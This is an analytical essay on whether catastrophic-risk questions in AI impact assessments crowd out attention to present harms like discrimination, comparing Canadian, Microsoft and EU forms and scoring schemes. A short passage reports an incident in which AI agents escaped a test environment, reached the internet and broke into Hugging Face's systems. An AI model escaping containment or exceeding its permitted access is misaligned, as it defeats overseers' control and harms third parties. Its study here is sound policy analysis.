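# Whether adding catastrophic-risk questions to AI impact assessments dilutes attention to present harms

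## What AI impact assessments ask and what the dispute is about

An AI impact assessment is a structured document, usually a questionnaire, in which an organisation sets out the harms an AI system may cause and what it will do about them. Governments and companies borrowed the idea from environmental, privacy and human rights impact assessments. Most AI assessments focus on present harms, meaning those with a documented record, such as discrimination, wrongful denial of services and loss of privacy.

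Some people who work on AI safety want AI impact assessments to cover catastrophic risk as well. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on the scale of a whole society or more, such as mass casualties or loss of human control over AI. Many AI ethics scholars fear that the added questions would cause dilution, with present harms getting less time, weight or scrutiny.

### What an assessment is for

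The assessor, the person or team who fills in the form, usually works for the organisation that is building the system or wants to use it. Most assessments are therefore self-assessments, and their value depends a good deal on who reads them afterwards.

*Assembling Accountability*, a comparison of impact assessments across several fields by the New York research institute Data & Society, attributes their appeal to the way one document can describe both what a system does and who should remedy its problems. A legislature can require such a document without writing a technical theory of algorithms into law. In 2018 the AI Now Institute, another New York research group, proposed an impact assessment for public agencies that was meant for outside readers. Communities affected by an agency's software would use the assessment to check the agency's claims and to decide where, or whether, the software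 was acceptable.

Data & Society also distinguishes impacts from harms. If a hiring algorithm makes more errors for women than for men, the impact is the difference in error rates, and the harm is that a woman unfairly misses out on a job. Assessors can measure impacts, but those measurements can diverge from what people actually suffer. A system can also do harm while working as intended. Accurate facial recognition, for example, can discourage people from joining a protest. The institute therefore wants assessors to keep impacts as close as possible to actual harms. This is hard to do for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there is no actual harm to compare the impact with.

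### Three forms

Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment when they automate an administrative decision. According to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, this has been required since April 2019, and the federal police and the veterans' department are among the bodies that have completed one. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current form as having 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Twenty of the risk questions concern a decision's impact on rights and freedoms, equality, dignity, privacy, health, economic interests and the sustainability of ecosystems, including how long the effects would last and whether anyone could reverse them. Another sixteen concern data, including personal information and bias. The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, procedural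 fairness and privacy.

A copy of the questionnaire on GCcollab, a wiki for Canadian public servants, begins with the respondent's name, the senior official responsible for the programme and the teams consulted. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat advises departments to use a team with mixed expertise and requires them to consult their lawyers. The team completes the form at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live. Assessors who do not know the answer to a question must pick the option with the lowest score.

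The answers add up to a score that puts the system at one of four levels, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as those for peer review and human involvement. The department then publishes the result, and the Secretariat's information office oversees compliance. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning model for employment insurance work. The department listed several safeguards, including random staff checks of claims where the model predicts no change in benefit.

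The Government of Canada has added questions to its form before. An early version, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, had about 57 questions, a later edition had 85, and the present one has 106. But the areas of impact still extend only to communities and ecosystems, not to a whole society.

Microsoft's template is an internal document that Microsoft (2022) released for outside comment. A product team describes the system and its intended uses, and for each use lists the stakeholders and the benefits and harms each might see. It then names demographic groups that might get worse service, lose out on things like jobs or housing, or face demeaning output. In a section on adverse impact, the team describes predictable failures and misuse, and considers whether misuse would affect marginalised groups differently.

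The same section contains three yes-or-no "Sensitive Use" triggers, which concern a person's legal position or life opportunities, physical or psychological injury, and human rights. If any answer is "yes", the team must notify Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and go through extra governance steps, according to the company's submission to the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a reporting scheme that the OECD hosts. Otherwise, the form's readers are reviewers the team chose, who sign off before development begins. The team revisits the form at least once a year, and the template does not call for publishing it.

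The third form comes from the EU AI Act, and deployers, meaning the organisations that put a system to use, will have to complete it from December 2027. Mantelero (2024), a law professor in Turin, traces this fundamental rights impact assessment to the European Parliament, which fought for it, and to the older practice of human rights impact assessment. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the duty falls on public bodies, on private firms that provide public services, and on users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems, when the system in question counts as high-risk. The assessment has six parts:

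- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will do so
- the categories of people and groups the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those people
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The deployer sends the completed form to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products under the Act. On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft of the questionnaire, which the EU's AI Office wrote with help from the Agency for Fundamental Rights. The draft follows the article's structure, as the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* explains, and is open for comment until 15 January 2027. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025),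 by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, describes the assessment as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond handing in the form.

Article 27 covers risks "likely to have an impact" on the people the deployer has identified, and the word "likely" gives a deployer good reason to leave out catastrophic risks that seem remote. The article also exempts high-risk systems used in critical infrastructure, including software that helps run water and electricity supplies. These are among the high-risk systems whose failure could hurt the most people at once.

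### A rights question beside a catastrophic one

One trigger in the Microsoft template is whether a system could "restrict, infringe upon, or undermine the ability to realize an individual's human rights". None of the three forms has a similar question about catastrophe. A hypothetical one might be, "Could this system help someone kill large numbers of people, or act in ways its operators cannot stop?"

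An assessor in a benefits office can answer the rights question using information the office already has, such as complaints, appeals and error rates for different groups. The invented question concerns a tail risk, an outcome with low probability and very large consequences, and the assessor has no past cases to consult. The answer is almost certainly no for a model that sorts insurance claims, and writing it takes a minute, but a serious answer for a model that can design experiments in biology might take specialists months. Much of the disagreement arises because some people have the first kind of system in mind and others the second.

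Opponents of adding catastrophic-risk questions argue that assessors and regulators have limited attention, and that vivid hypothetical disasters will draw it away from people AI systems are harming now. They also argue that companies may be more comfortable discussing a distant danger than a present one they could fix.

Supporters argue that a dangerous system can pass an assessment built around harm to individuals because no question covers the danger. They think adding catastrophic-risk questions need not take much attention away from present harms and may help address them, since both kinds of harm call for testing, monitoring and someone with the power to stop a release.

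### Four ways of adding catastrophic risk

"Adding catastrophic risk" can mean at least four different things, and an objection to one of them may miss the others.

The smallest change is to add a severity level. Canada's scale, for example, could get a fifth level for harm to a whole society. Assessors would have little more to write, but a "very high impact" on a person's rights would no longer be the highest level. Because Canada determines the level from a score, the form would also need a question that could raise a system's score enough to reach the fifth level.

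Adding catastrophic-risk questions for every team would produce an integrated assessment, one form that covers both present harms and catastrophic risk. In Microsoft's template, the natural place for these questions is beside the one on misuse. A team building a spelling checker would have to answer them too.

In a tiered assessment, a few screening questions determine which systems need the catastrophic-risk module. Microsoft's triggers already work similarly for injury and human rights. Tiering adds little work for ordinary systems, but it relies heavily on the screening questions and on the assessor answering them candidly.

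The last option is to assess catastrophic risks separately and leave the rights form as it is. The EU does roughly this. Article 27 covers the use of particular systems, while a code of practice covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which companies build into many products. Developers of the most capable models who follow the code write a Safety and Security Framework describing how they manage systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to such models. The two processes overlap, because systemic risk includes risks to fundamental rights as well as to safety.

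The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code expects these developers to specify who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. They must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Article 27 has no similar rule on resources for a rights assessment, so two separate documents can still receive very unequal effort.

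### Four places where dilution could occur

No known study compares the same assessment form with and without catastrophic-risk questions. Dilution could occur in four places. Each existing finding concerns one of them and is weak evidence about the others.

The assessor's time is the most obvious resource that the questions would compete for. Microsoft's guide to its template lists fairness and the whole section on adverse impact among the parts that need teamwork. Questions about catastrophe would probably go into the adverse impact section, and so compete for the same meetings. Lawmakers already consider time spent on forms worth reducing. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July with the stated aim of simplifying it. Article 27, as reproduced in RGPD's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, now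 lets deployers refer to a data protection assessment they have already done instead of repeating it.

Adding catastrophic-risk questions could also reduce the weight of present harms in a score or ranking, even if the assessor spends as long on discrimination as before. The risk depends on the form's design. Canada's form adds all its risk answers into one total, so a new block of questions would shrink the share that comes from privacy or equality. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for EU-funded researchers that avoids this. Each right gets its own rating for likelihood and severity, on four levels, with no numbers and no averaging across rights. An entry for catastrophe therefore could not lower the rating for non-discrimination, although a hurried reader might still turn to the catastrophe first.

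A team can fill in a form carefully and a reviewer or regulator can then skim it, so scrutiny may fall while the paperwork stays the same. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), which gives advice for EU-funded research, provides one questionnaire for researchers and another for their reviewers. This at least treats reviewing as a separate task. Separate assessments do not remove the problem if the same office reviews them. The EU's AI Office, for instance, supervises general-purpose models and also wrote the draft questionnaire for Article 27.

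The political agenda is furthest from any assessment form. It covers what legislators take up, what funders pay for and what journalists report, and it affects whether a duty to assess rights exists at all. Article 27 is in the AI Act because members of the European Parliament worked to get it there. If talk of catastrophe used up that kind of effort, some laws like it would not pass, and redesigning a questionnaire would not make up for their absence.

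## The argument that catastrophic-risk questions crowd out present harms

Most of the critics who fear dilution write about public debate and policy, and few of them mention assessment forms. For their argument to apply to a form, adding new questions must somehow weaken the answers to the old ones. The new questions might use up the assessor's time, lower the score a system receives, shift the assessor's attention from the people affected to the model, or give a company a safer subject to write about. Each of these explanations has its own premises, so evidence against one doesn't refute the others.

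### Time

Suppose an assessor has 80 minutes to answer 40 questions, or two minutes per question. Adding ten questions about catastrophe without adding time reduces this to 1.6 minutes. This made-up example illustrates three assumptions behind the argument: the assessor's total time stays the same, the new questions take as long as the old ones, and less time per question means worse answers.

The effect on the original 40 questions depends largely on how long the ten new ones take. If an assessor can answer "no" to each new question in ten seconds, as a benefits office assessing a claims-sorting model could, the new questions take less than two minutes in total and leave about 1.96 minutes for each original question. If the new questions take four minutes each, they use half the session and leave one minute for each original question. This larger loss would fall on teams whose systems raise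 a serious possibility of catastrophe, and many of those teams work for large companies that could pay for more hours.

The total time available for an assessment may not be fixed either. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gives departments no time limit for its questionnaire, and a team completes it twice, so a team could hold another meeting to complete a longer form. The argument is stronger where the work depends on one person, such as a department's only privacy specialist, whose hours don't increase with the length of the form.

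Some of the critics want assessments to cover more, so their objection cannot be to length alone. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, sort the harms of general-purpose models into 14 categories, from harm to individuals to damage to the natural world, and offer the scheme as a way to assess the impacts of algorithms. An assessor who had to consider all 14 categories would run short of time too. The critics therefore need to show that these harms deserve the time more than catastrophes do, and the reason they give is that researchers have already documented these harms.

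Screening could save some assessment time. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration*, a template for laws on algorithmic decisions by public bodies, put screening and scoping before the questionnaire and list systems that need no assessment.

If lack of time is the problem, adding catastrophic-risk questions should make answers about discrimination and privacy shorter and vaguer, and giving assessors more time should reverse this. This part of the argument fails if assessors with a strict time limit answer the discrimination and privacy questions equally well with and without the added questions.

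### Scores

Some forms grade a system by its share of the maximum score. A system with 56 points out of 100 would score 56%. If catastrophic-risk questions worth 20 points were added to the form, and the assessor truthfully answered "no" to all of them, the score would fall to 47% (56 out of 120), although the system had not changed.

This example is also invented, but Canada's form does use percentages. A score of up to 25% puts a system at Level I, 26% to 50% at Level II, 51% to 75% at Level III, and anything higher at Level IV. The system in the example would drop from Level III to Level II. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* shows what the department would then no longer have to do.

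| Requirement | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | The system may decide without direct human involvement | A human must decide |
| Approval before launch | None | The deputy head, who runs the department |
| Staff training | Documentation on the system | Documentation and training courses |
| Public notice | A plain-language notice | A plain-language notice and published details of the system |

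The current form has a maximum of 169 risk points, so a system with 95 points scores 56%. Adding questions worth 21 points, all answered "no", would lower its score to exactly 50% and move it down to Level II. The form's existing questions about the project are worth about the same, at 22 points.

Only systems just above a threshold would drop a level. Raising the maximum by a fifth, as in the example, moves systems that scored 51% to 60% from Level III to Level II, those at 76% to 90% from Level IV to Level III, and those at 26% to 30% from Level II to Level I. Systems that drop to Level I would also no longer need peer review, which the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires only from Level II upwards. Systems already at Level I, such as the employment insurance model in the previous section, which has 30 points, cannot drop further.

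Canada's rule that unknown answers get the lowest score would make the problem worse, because few civil servants will know whether a system could contribute to a catastrophe. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) argues that "risk" is the wrong word for such harms because it implies some knowledge of their probabilities. On the Canadian form, each catastrophic-risk question answered "I don't know" would raise the maximum possible score while adding as little as possible to the system's own score.

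The maximum score has already grown once without any change to the thresholds. It was 126 points in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 85-question edition, so a system with 65 points was at 52%, or Level III. The same 65 points today would be 38%, or Level II. But most of the added points are for questions about the system, the algorithm, its impact and its data, so an ordinary system would probably score some of them. Nearly every system in a government office would score zero on catastrophic-risk questions.

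This is the easiest of the four problems to fix. The government could lower the thresholds when it adds questions, or score catastrophic risk separately. New questions about mitigation can instead raise a system's score. Canada's form takes 15% off a system's risk score when the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points. A department with 62 of the 77 available points qualifies. If the form added ten points for safeguards against catastrophe that the department lacks, its share would fall to 71% and it would lose the reduction. A system with 95 risk points would then score 56% instead of 48% and move up to Level III.

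Forms that multiply likelihood by severity would have a different problem, because an assessor's made-up probability could put a catastrophe at the top of the list. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of wrongly denying benefits to 1,000 people, and an assessor guesses that it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected number of people harmed is 500 in the first case and 800,000 in the second.

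Loi, Müller and Spielkamp object to this kind of arithmetic in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in September 2025. They point out that estimates of the chance of extinction are personal judgements, unlike the observed frequency of a coin landing heads. They also think that larger numbers elsewhere cannot outweigh breaches of basic rights. They write that work on present harms and work on distant harms could in theory help each other, but not while one side's method guarantees that its own concern comes first.

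They mainly criticize longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today. A form can cover mass casualties without relying on that view or on calculations of expected deaths, and none of the three forms in the previous section uses expected deaths to rank harms. AlgorithmWatch, which builds tools for fundamental rights impact assessments, also says it takes long-term risks seriously. Its objection therefore applies only to some ways of scoring catastrophic risk.

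Anyone could measure the effect on Canadian scores by adding a hypothetical block of zero-scoring questions to each assessment that departments have published and counting how many systems change level. If few systems score just above a threshold, the problem is small.

### How the questions frame the risk

A form also shapes how assessors understand risk and who they think should deal with it. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) argue that current discussion treats risk as a property of AI models that technical experts can measure and reduce, and that this pushes aside questions about rights, accountability and remedy. Domino is a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School and Weedon is a researcher at Columbia University. Their article appeared in September 2026, after two weeks of public warnings from leaders of the top AI companies.

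One of their examples is an incident from that summer, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. News reports described a "rogue" agent and an AI out of control. Domino and Weedon draw attention to what people had done, noting that the test's designers had made choices that contributed to the break-in and that an OpenAI team had noticed an agent from the experiment reaching the internet back in May.

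Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, uses a bridge collapse to illustrate the point. In a passage from a WIRED interview that Moskovitz (2026) posted online, she remarks that people ask who built the bridge so badly, and nobody asks why it decided to fall.

Domino and Weedon discuss lists of AI risks but not impact assessments. Their discussion extends easily to assessments, though, because a form's questions are a list of risks that someone must respond to. The previous section's invented question asked whether a system could help someone kill large numbers of people. The obvious person to answer it is an engineer or a weapons specialist, and the obvious response is a filter or a delayed release. But someone whom a system has wrongly refused a benefit needs an explanation, an appeal and the missing money, which a filter does not provide.

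Peer review is one place where catastrophic-risk questions could crowd out present harms. At Levels II and III, the earlier edition of Canada's directive requires only one outside expert. A department worried about its answers on catastrophe might choose a security specialist and meet the requirement without having anyone who knows about discrimination review the system.

Catastrophic-risk questions could also miss slow routes to disaster. Loi and colleagues describe one in which rights violations weaken democracy, and a weakened democracy cannot coordinate against larger threats. They suspect that people who model extinction neglect such routes because short causal chains are easier to model, though they say establishing this would take empirical research. A form with questions about bioweapons and loss of control but none about the slow erosion of institutions would have the same gap.

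Domínguez Hernández and colleagues use the term "visibility gap" for the mismatch between documented harms and the speculative risks that governments discuss. Their examples are the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, both from 2023. To show how much these initiatives overlooked, they reviewed 167 papers on the harms of AI models, many of them about bias and discrimination. The review is good evidence that researchers had documented a wide range of harms by then. However, it does not measure how the two initiatives divided their time, and it cannot show that discussing catastrophic risks caused them to overlook other harms.

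A related worry is that present harms look trivial beside human extinction. Jecker, a bioethicist at the University of Washington, and four co-authors made this argument in April 2024 in *Beyond the robot apocalypse*. They voice the reaction of a reader who has absorbed the warnings: "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" Their argument is about public debate, as are the survey experiments in which Hoes and Gilardi tested a similar claim. An assessor who must answer every question is in a different position from a newspaper reader, who can stop after the headline. A reviewer is closer to the newspaper reader, since the reviewer decides which answers to follow up.

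One reply is that the technical framing was there before catastrophic-risk questions. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, finds that the Act gives limited attention to fundamental rights because it is mainly a product safety law. If so, leaving catastrophic-risk questions out of a rights assessment would not put affected people at its centre. Companies can also overlook these people without any mention of extinction, as in Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' everyday example of a company that discovers racial bias in its hiring software and worries mostly about its reputation.

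The questions could also be worded to place responsibility with people, by asking who has the authority to shut the system down, who warned about it, and who would compensate the victims. Such questions suit a wrongful benefit decision as well as a disaster. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident left governance out of scope, but its report still set out several of the human decisions that led to the break-in. Some dangers do lie largely in the model, though. A model that can help design a pathogen can do so whichever office is using it, and somebody with technical knowledge has to test it.

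If framing causes dilution, the effect should appear even when assessors have all the time they want. Assessors whose form includes the catastrophic-risk questions should list more technical safeguards and fewer remedies, and consult engineers more often and affected people less. Moving those questions to the end of the form should weaken any contrast effect for assessors who work through it in order. If adding the questions doesn't change the remedies or consultations, the critics are wrong about this mechanism, at least for forms.

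### Which dangers companies prefer to discuss

The last mechanism is a company's incentive to avoid lawsuits. A company that admits its software discriminates may be giving evidence to people who will sue it, but admitting that the software might one day threaten humanity gives nobody a legal claim today. If one form covers both, the company has a reason to write at length about catastrophic risk and briefly about discrimination.

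Gebru has made a similar argument for years, though about public debate rather than impact assessments. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites her remarks at a digital rights conference in June 2023, where she called the talk of existential threats a diversion by people who were also investing heavily in AI companies. In an October 2026 interview, Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that AI executives advertise their systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves, so as to avoid being "liable through existing laws". She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026) reports that two days before the interview, the heads of several AI companies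 signed voluntary safety standards at the White House.

The critics' favourite evidence dates from 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Around the same time, he suggested that the EU's planned AI law might force OpenAI to leave Europe. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever Receding Horizon of the Future* notes that the law was about present concerns, such as copyright, privacy and the use of AI by police.

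Loi and colleagues explain why extinction might be a comfortable subject for AI companies. If AI stays under control, the company keeps its profits, and if it does not, nobody will be left to care about them. Neither outcome costs the company anything soon. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, September 2026) made a version of the crowding-out argument for newspaper readers, with data centres and military AI as the neglected harms.

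In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) adds that the public may come to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. Writing in November 2025, El Louadi ranked catastrophe well below job losses and bias, partly because nobody had observed the dangerous behaviour that the warnings describe. The break-in at Hugging Face the following summer makes this ranking harder to defend, although it was not a catastrophe.

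Swoboda and colleagues have given the distraction argument its most careful examination. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation.
- It lets companies steer public debate towards the future.
- It leads politicians to legislate for future AI.

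The second premise is that these effects distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find both premises weakly supported. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they see no evidence that warnings about extinction caused this. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the warnings. More investment could also pay for work on both present and catastrophic harms. Academics, politicians and charity workers signed the 2023 statement alongside the executives.

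One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check the reasoning themselves. That reasoning is limited because a lack of evidence for a causal link does not show that there is no link. The paper also deals with public discussion, not the narrower question of whether a company would use one half of a questionnaire to avoid the other half.

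Company leaders disagree about how much attention distant dangers deserve. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on existential threats at the UK summit. Both made the critics' argument on behalf of companies that sell AI. Dismissing catastrophic risk can also serve a company's interests, particularly if it does not want the government to restrict its most capable models.

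Anthropic has already faced such restrictions. In June 2026 a US export control order led it to suspend access to its new model, Fable 5. According to Domino and Weedon, officials worried that users could get around the model's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks, which Anthropic disputed. The government later lifted the restrictions but never set out a clear standard of evidence. After this episode, a company might hesitate to write freely about the dangers of its own model. However, cyberattacks are a nearer danger than extinction, so the case does not show that companies have reason to fear writing about the most remote scenarios.

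The mechanism also depends on who completes the form. Canadian departments and most of the bodies covered by Article 27 use AI rather than sell it, so they gain little from making it sound powerful. They may still prefer a catastrophic-risk question they can answer with "no" to one about how many people their system has wrongly turned down.

If convenience matters, we would expect companies completing an integrated assessment to write most about dangers they can't be sued for, and the imbalance to be greatest where discrimination law is strong. We would expect less of an imbalance from government departments. We would also expect companies to support new duties to assess catastrophic risk while resisting duties to assess effects on rights. If they oppose both equally, convenience explains very little.

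## The argument that harm-focused forms miss catastrophic risk

Supporters of catastrophic-risk questions think the problem is how the forms are designed. An assessor who starts from an intended use, lists the people it affects and looks for known kinds of harm can answer every question truthfully without recording the worst danger. More time or a stricter reviewer would not help much, because no question prompts the assessor to consider that danger.

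*Algorithmic Black Swans*, by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, makes a detailed version of this case. "Black swan" is the writer Nassim Taleb's term for an event with extreme effects that is hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards. Kolt agrees that governments must also deal with bias, privacy and accountability. While the EU AI Act was still a draft, Kolt argued that the American and European proposals had gaps in their coverage of general-purpose systems, misuse, and damage to institutions. Kolt was writing about laws rather than questionnaires, but impact assessments have much the same gaps.

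### What the forms take for granted

Canada's form covers an administrative decision, Microsoft's covers a system's intended uses, and Article 27 covers the deployer's own process. A general-purpose model has no single use to assess, and any defect in the model carries over to every product that contains it. Kolt compares this to a flaw in a widely used software framework that exposed the financial records of 143 million people in 2017.

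Suppose 200 hospitals use AI to decide which patients need urgent care, and each has a 1% chance per year of a serious failure. If the failures are independent, about two hospitals have one in a typical year, and nearby hospitals can take their patients. If all 200 use the same model and the fault is in the model, there is a 1% chance each year that they all fail at once. The average is still two failures a year, but no nearby hospital can take the patients. Each hospital's form would record the same 1% chance of failure in both cases.

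Only the model's developer, or someone who reads all 200 forms, could notice the difference. Deployers send their Article 27 assessments to a market surveillance authority, which could in principle count how many of the assessed systems depend on one model. But none of the assessment's six parts covers which model a system runs on.

Misuse is also hard to capture, because the forms concentrate on people the assessor expects the system to affect, and a misused system may harm people the assessor never considered. Kolt gives the example of drug-discovery models that researchers adapted to design 40,000 chemical warfare agents in six hours. An honest list of stakeholders for the original models might have included chemists, patients and trial volunteers. The draft AI Act exempted systems developed for scientific research, and only two of its 85 operative provisions dealt with malicious use.

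Microsoft's template includes a question about misuse, so it does not miss catastrophic risk entirely. But its follow-up question about marginalised groups, though sensible for a hiring tool, has little relevance to a chemical weapon.

The third gap concerns slow damage to social and political institutions. Kolt describes recommendation algorithms that earn more clicks by making people's tastes more predictable, which can mean making their politics more extreme. Each user may lose very little, so an assessor looking for harm to individuals would see little of the damage. Canada's draft Artificial Intelligence and Data Act defined harm as an individual's physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss. Many of the critics would agree with Kolt about this gap. Loi and colleagues also worry that a weakened democracy cannot respond to larger threats.

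Since Kolt wrote, the final AI Act has added duties for general-purpose models, which narrows the gap. But an Article 27 assessment still starts from one deployer's use of one system.

### Why firms and lawmakers neglect extreme events

Kolt doubts that companies will fill these gaps on their own. AI developers compete to release the most capable system, and a developer that pauses to make its system safer may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Developers also bear only part of the harm their systems cause.

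Kolt illustrates this with AI tools that write code. If a tool produces insecure software, the people who use that software suffer most, though they may never have heard of the tool. They would struggle to prove that the tool's developer was responsible, and each may have lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. If the total damage is large enough, no single company or insurer could pay for it.

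Companies could spend too little on preventing catastrophe even if, as critics suspect, they like to talk about it, because prevention costs more than talk. A company could fill pages of an integrated assessment with warnings about loss of control and still spend almost nothing on testing for it, so the length of its answer would be a poor measure of how seriously it takes the risk.

Lawmakers neglect extreme events for other reasons too. Kolt argues that people tend to overlook rare events with large consequences, and that conventional risk analysis encourages officials to dismiss anything that seems improbable or is hard to quantify. Timing is also a problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, nobody can predict its social effects, and by the time they are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is difficult and expensive. Kolt proposes that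 governments give worst-case outcomes more weight when they compare costs and benefits. There is a precedent in a US environmental rule that once required agencies to analyse the worst case.

Asking researchers a broad question about harm has not overcome these habits. Since 2020, the AI conference NeurIPS has required authors to submit a statement or similar document about their work's effects on society. Kolt cites an interview study of leading AI researchers, which concluded that the statements had not seriously addressed the spread of dangerous technology. The study also found that ethical review mostly gave researchers an incentive to change what they wrote in their papers.

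A supporter could conclude that the questions on forms should be more specific, such as asking whether anyone has tested whether the model can help with weapons, while a critic could conclude that forms change little beyond what people write. The interviews were about broad statements, so they cannot show which conclusion is right.

### How a risk grid ranks a catastrophe

A form that includes catastrophic risks can still rank them at the bottom of the list. Many organisations rank risks on a five-by-five grid. The assessor scores likelihood from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (almost certain) and severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), then multiplies the two. An almost certain, moderate harm scores 5 × 3 = 15. A very unlikely catastrophe scores 1 × 5 = 5, the same as an almost certain but negligible harm (5 × 1).

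Suppose the moderate harm is certain to kill ten people a year, and the catastrophe has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing a million. Expected deaths, the probability multiplied by the number who would die, are 10 a year for the moderate harm and 100 for the catastrophe. The moderate harm scores three times as high on the grid, although its expected toll is a tenth of the catastrophe's.

The scales cause the error. The catastrophe would kill 100,000 times as many people as the moderate harm, but its severity score is less than twice as high. It is also 10,000 times less likely, but its likelihood score is still a fifth as high.

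An organisation could fix this by making each step on the scales represent a factor of ten and adding the scores instead of multiplying them. Ten deaths would then score 1 and a million deaths 6, while certainty would score 0 and a 1-in-10,000 chance −4. The moderate harm would total 1 and the catastrophe 2, which matches the order of their expected deaths.

Better scales don't make the guesses about probability more accurate, though. If the chance of the catastrophe were 1 in 100,000, the two harms would have the same expected toll. If it were 1 in a million, the moderate harm's expected toll would be ten times larger, and the grid's ranking would have been correct. An assessor would probably give all of these probabilities a likelihood score of 1, and has no records to help distinguish them.

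The Canadian, Microsoft and EU forms do not multiply scores in this way. The example is mainly a warning to organisations that plan to add catastrophic risks to an existing grid and assume the top severity level will cover them.

### How experts rank the risks

The grid example depends on a probability that cannot be found in any record. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked experts for probabilities of this kind. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round.

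The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years and rated severity only for those they knew about. For each of these, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would take no further precautions against AI risks, and once assuming that they would take cost-effective ones.

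These five risks had the highest average severity if nobody took further precautions:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe releases | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
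| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Discrimination was not among these five, nor among the five risks experts chose most often when each could name up to three top concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by concentration of power, disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality, and dangerous capabilities.

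The experts still took discrimination seriously. They gave all 24 risks, including discrimination, at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm even with cost-effective precautions. Under the study's severity scale, published by MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, unequal treatment counts as catastrophic if it becomes systemic oppression worldwide. One expert gave discrimination a 70% chance of causing "substantial" harm, a 30% chance of "severe" harm and a 0% chance of catastrophic harm, citing the rapid spread of AI in hiring, credit, insurance, healthcare and criminal justice.

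Average severity has a weakness similar to the grid's. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* describes a risk with a 5% chance of catastrophe and an average severity of 2.55. If that 5% moved down from "catastrophic" to "severe", the average would fall only to 2.50. The study's ranking seems to show this effect. Experts gave AI that pursues its own goals about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, well above the figure for false information, yet false information made the top five for average severity and AI that pursues its own goals did not.

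A 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm includes the chance of a large enough financial loss, so it is not the chance of a million deaths alone. The categories also overlap, and the researchers warn in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) against combining the figures into one overall probability. A reader of *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether AI had increased all these risks or had only become associated with them as its use spread.

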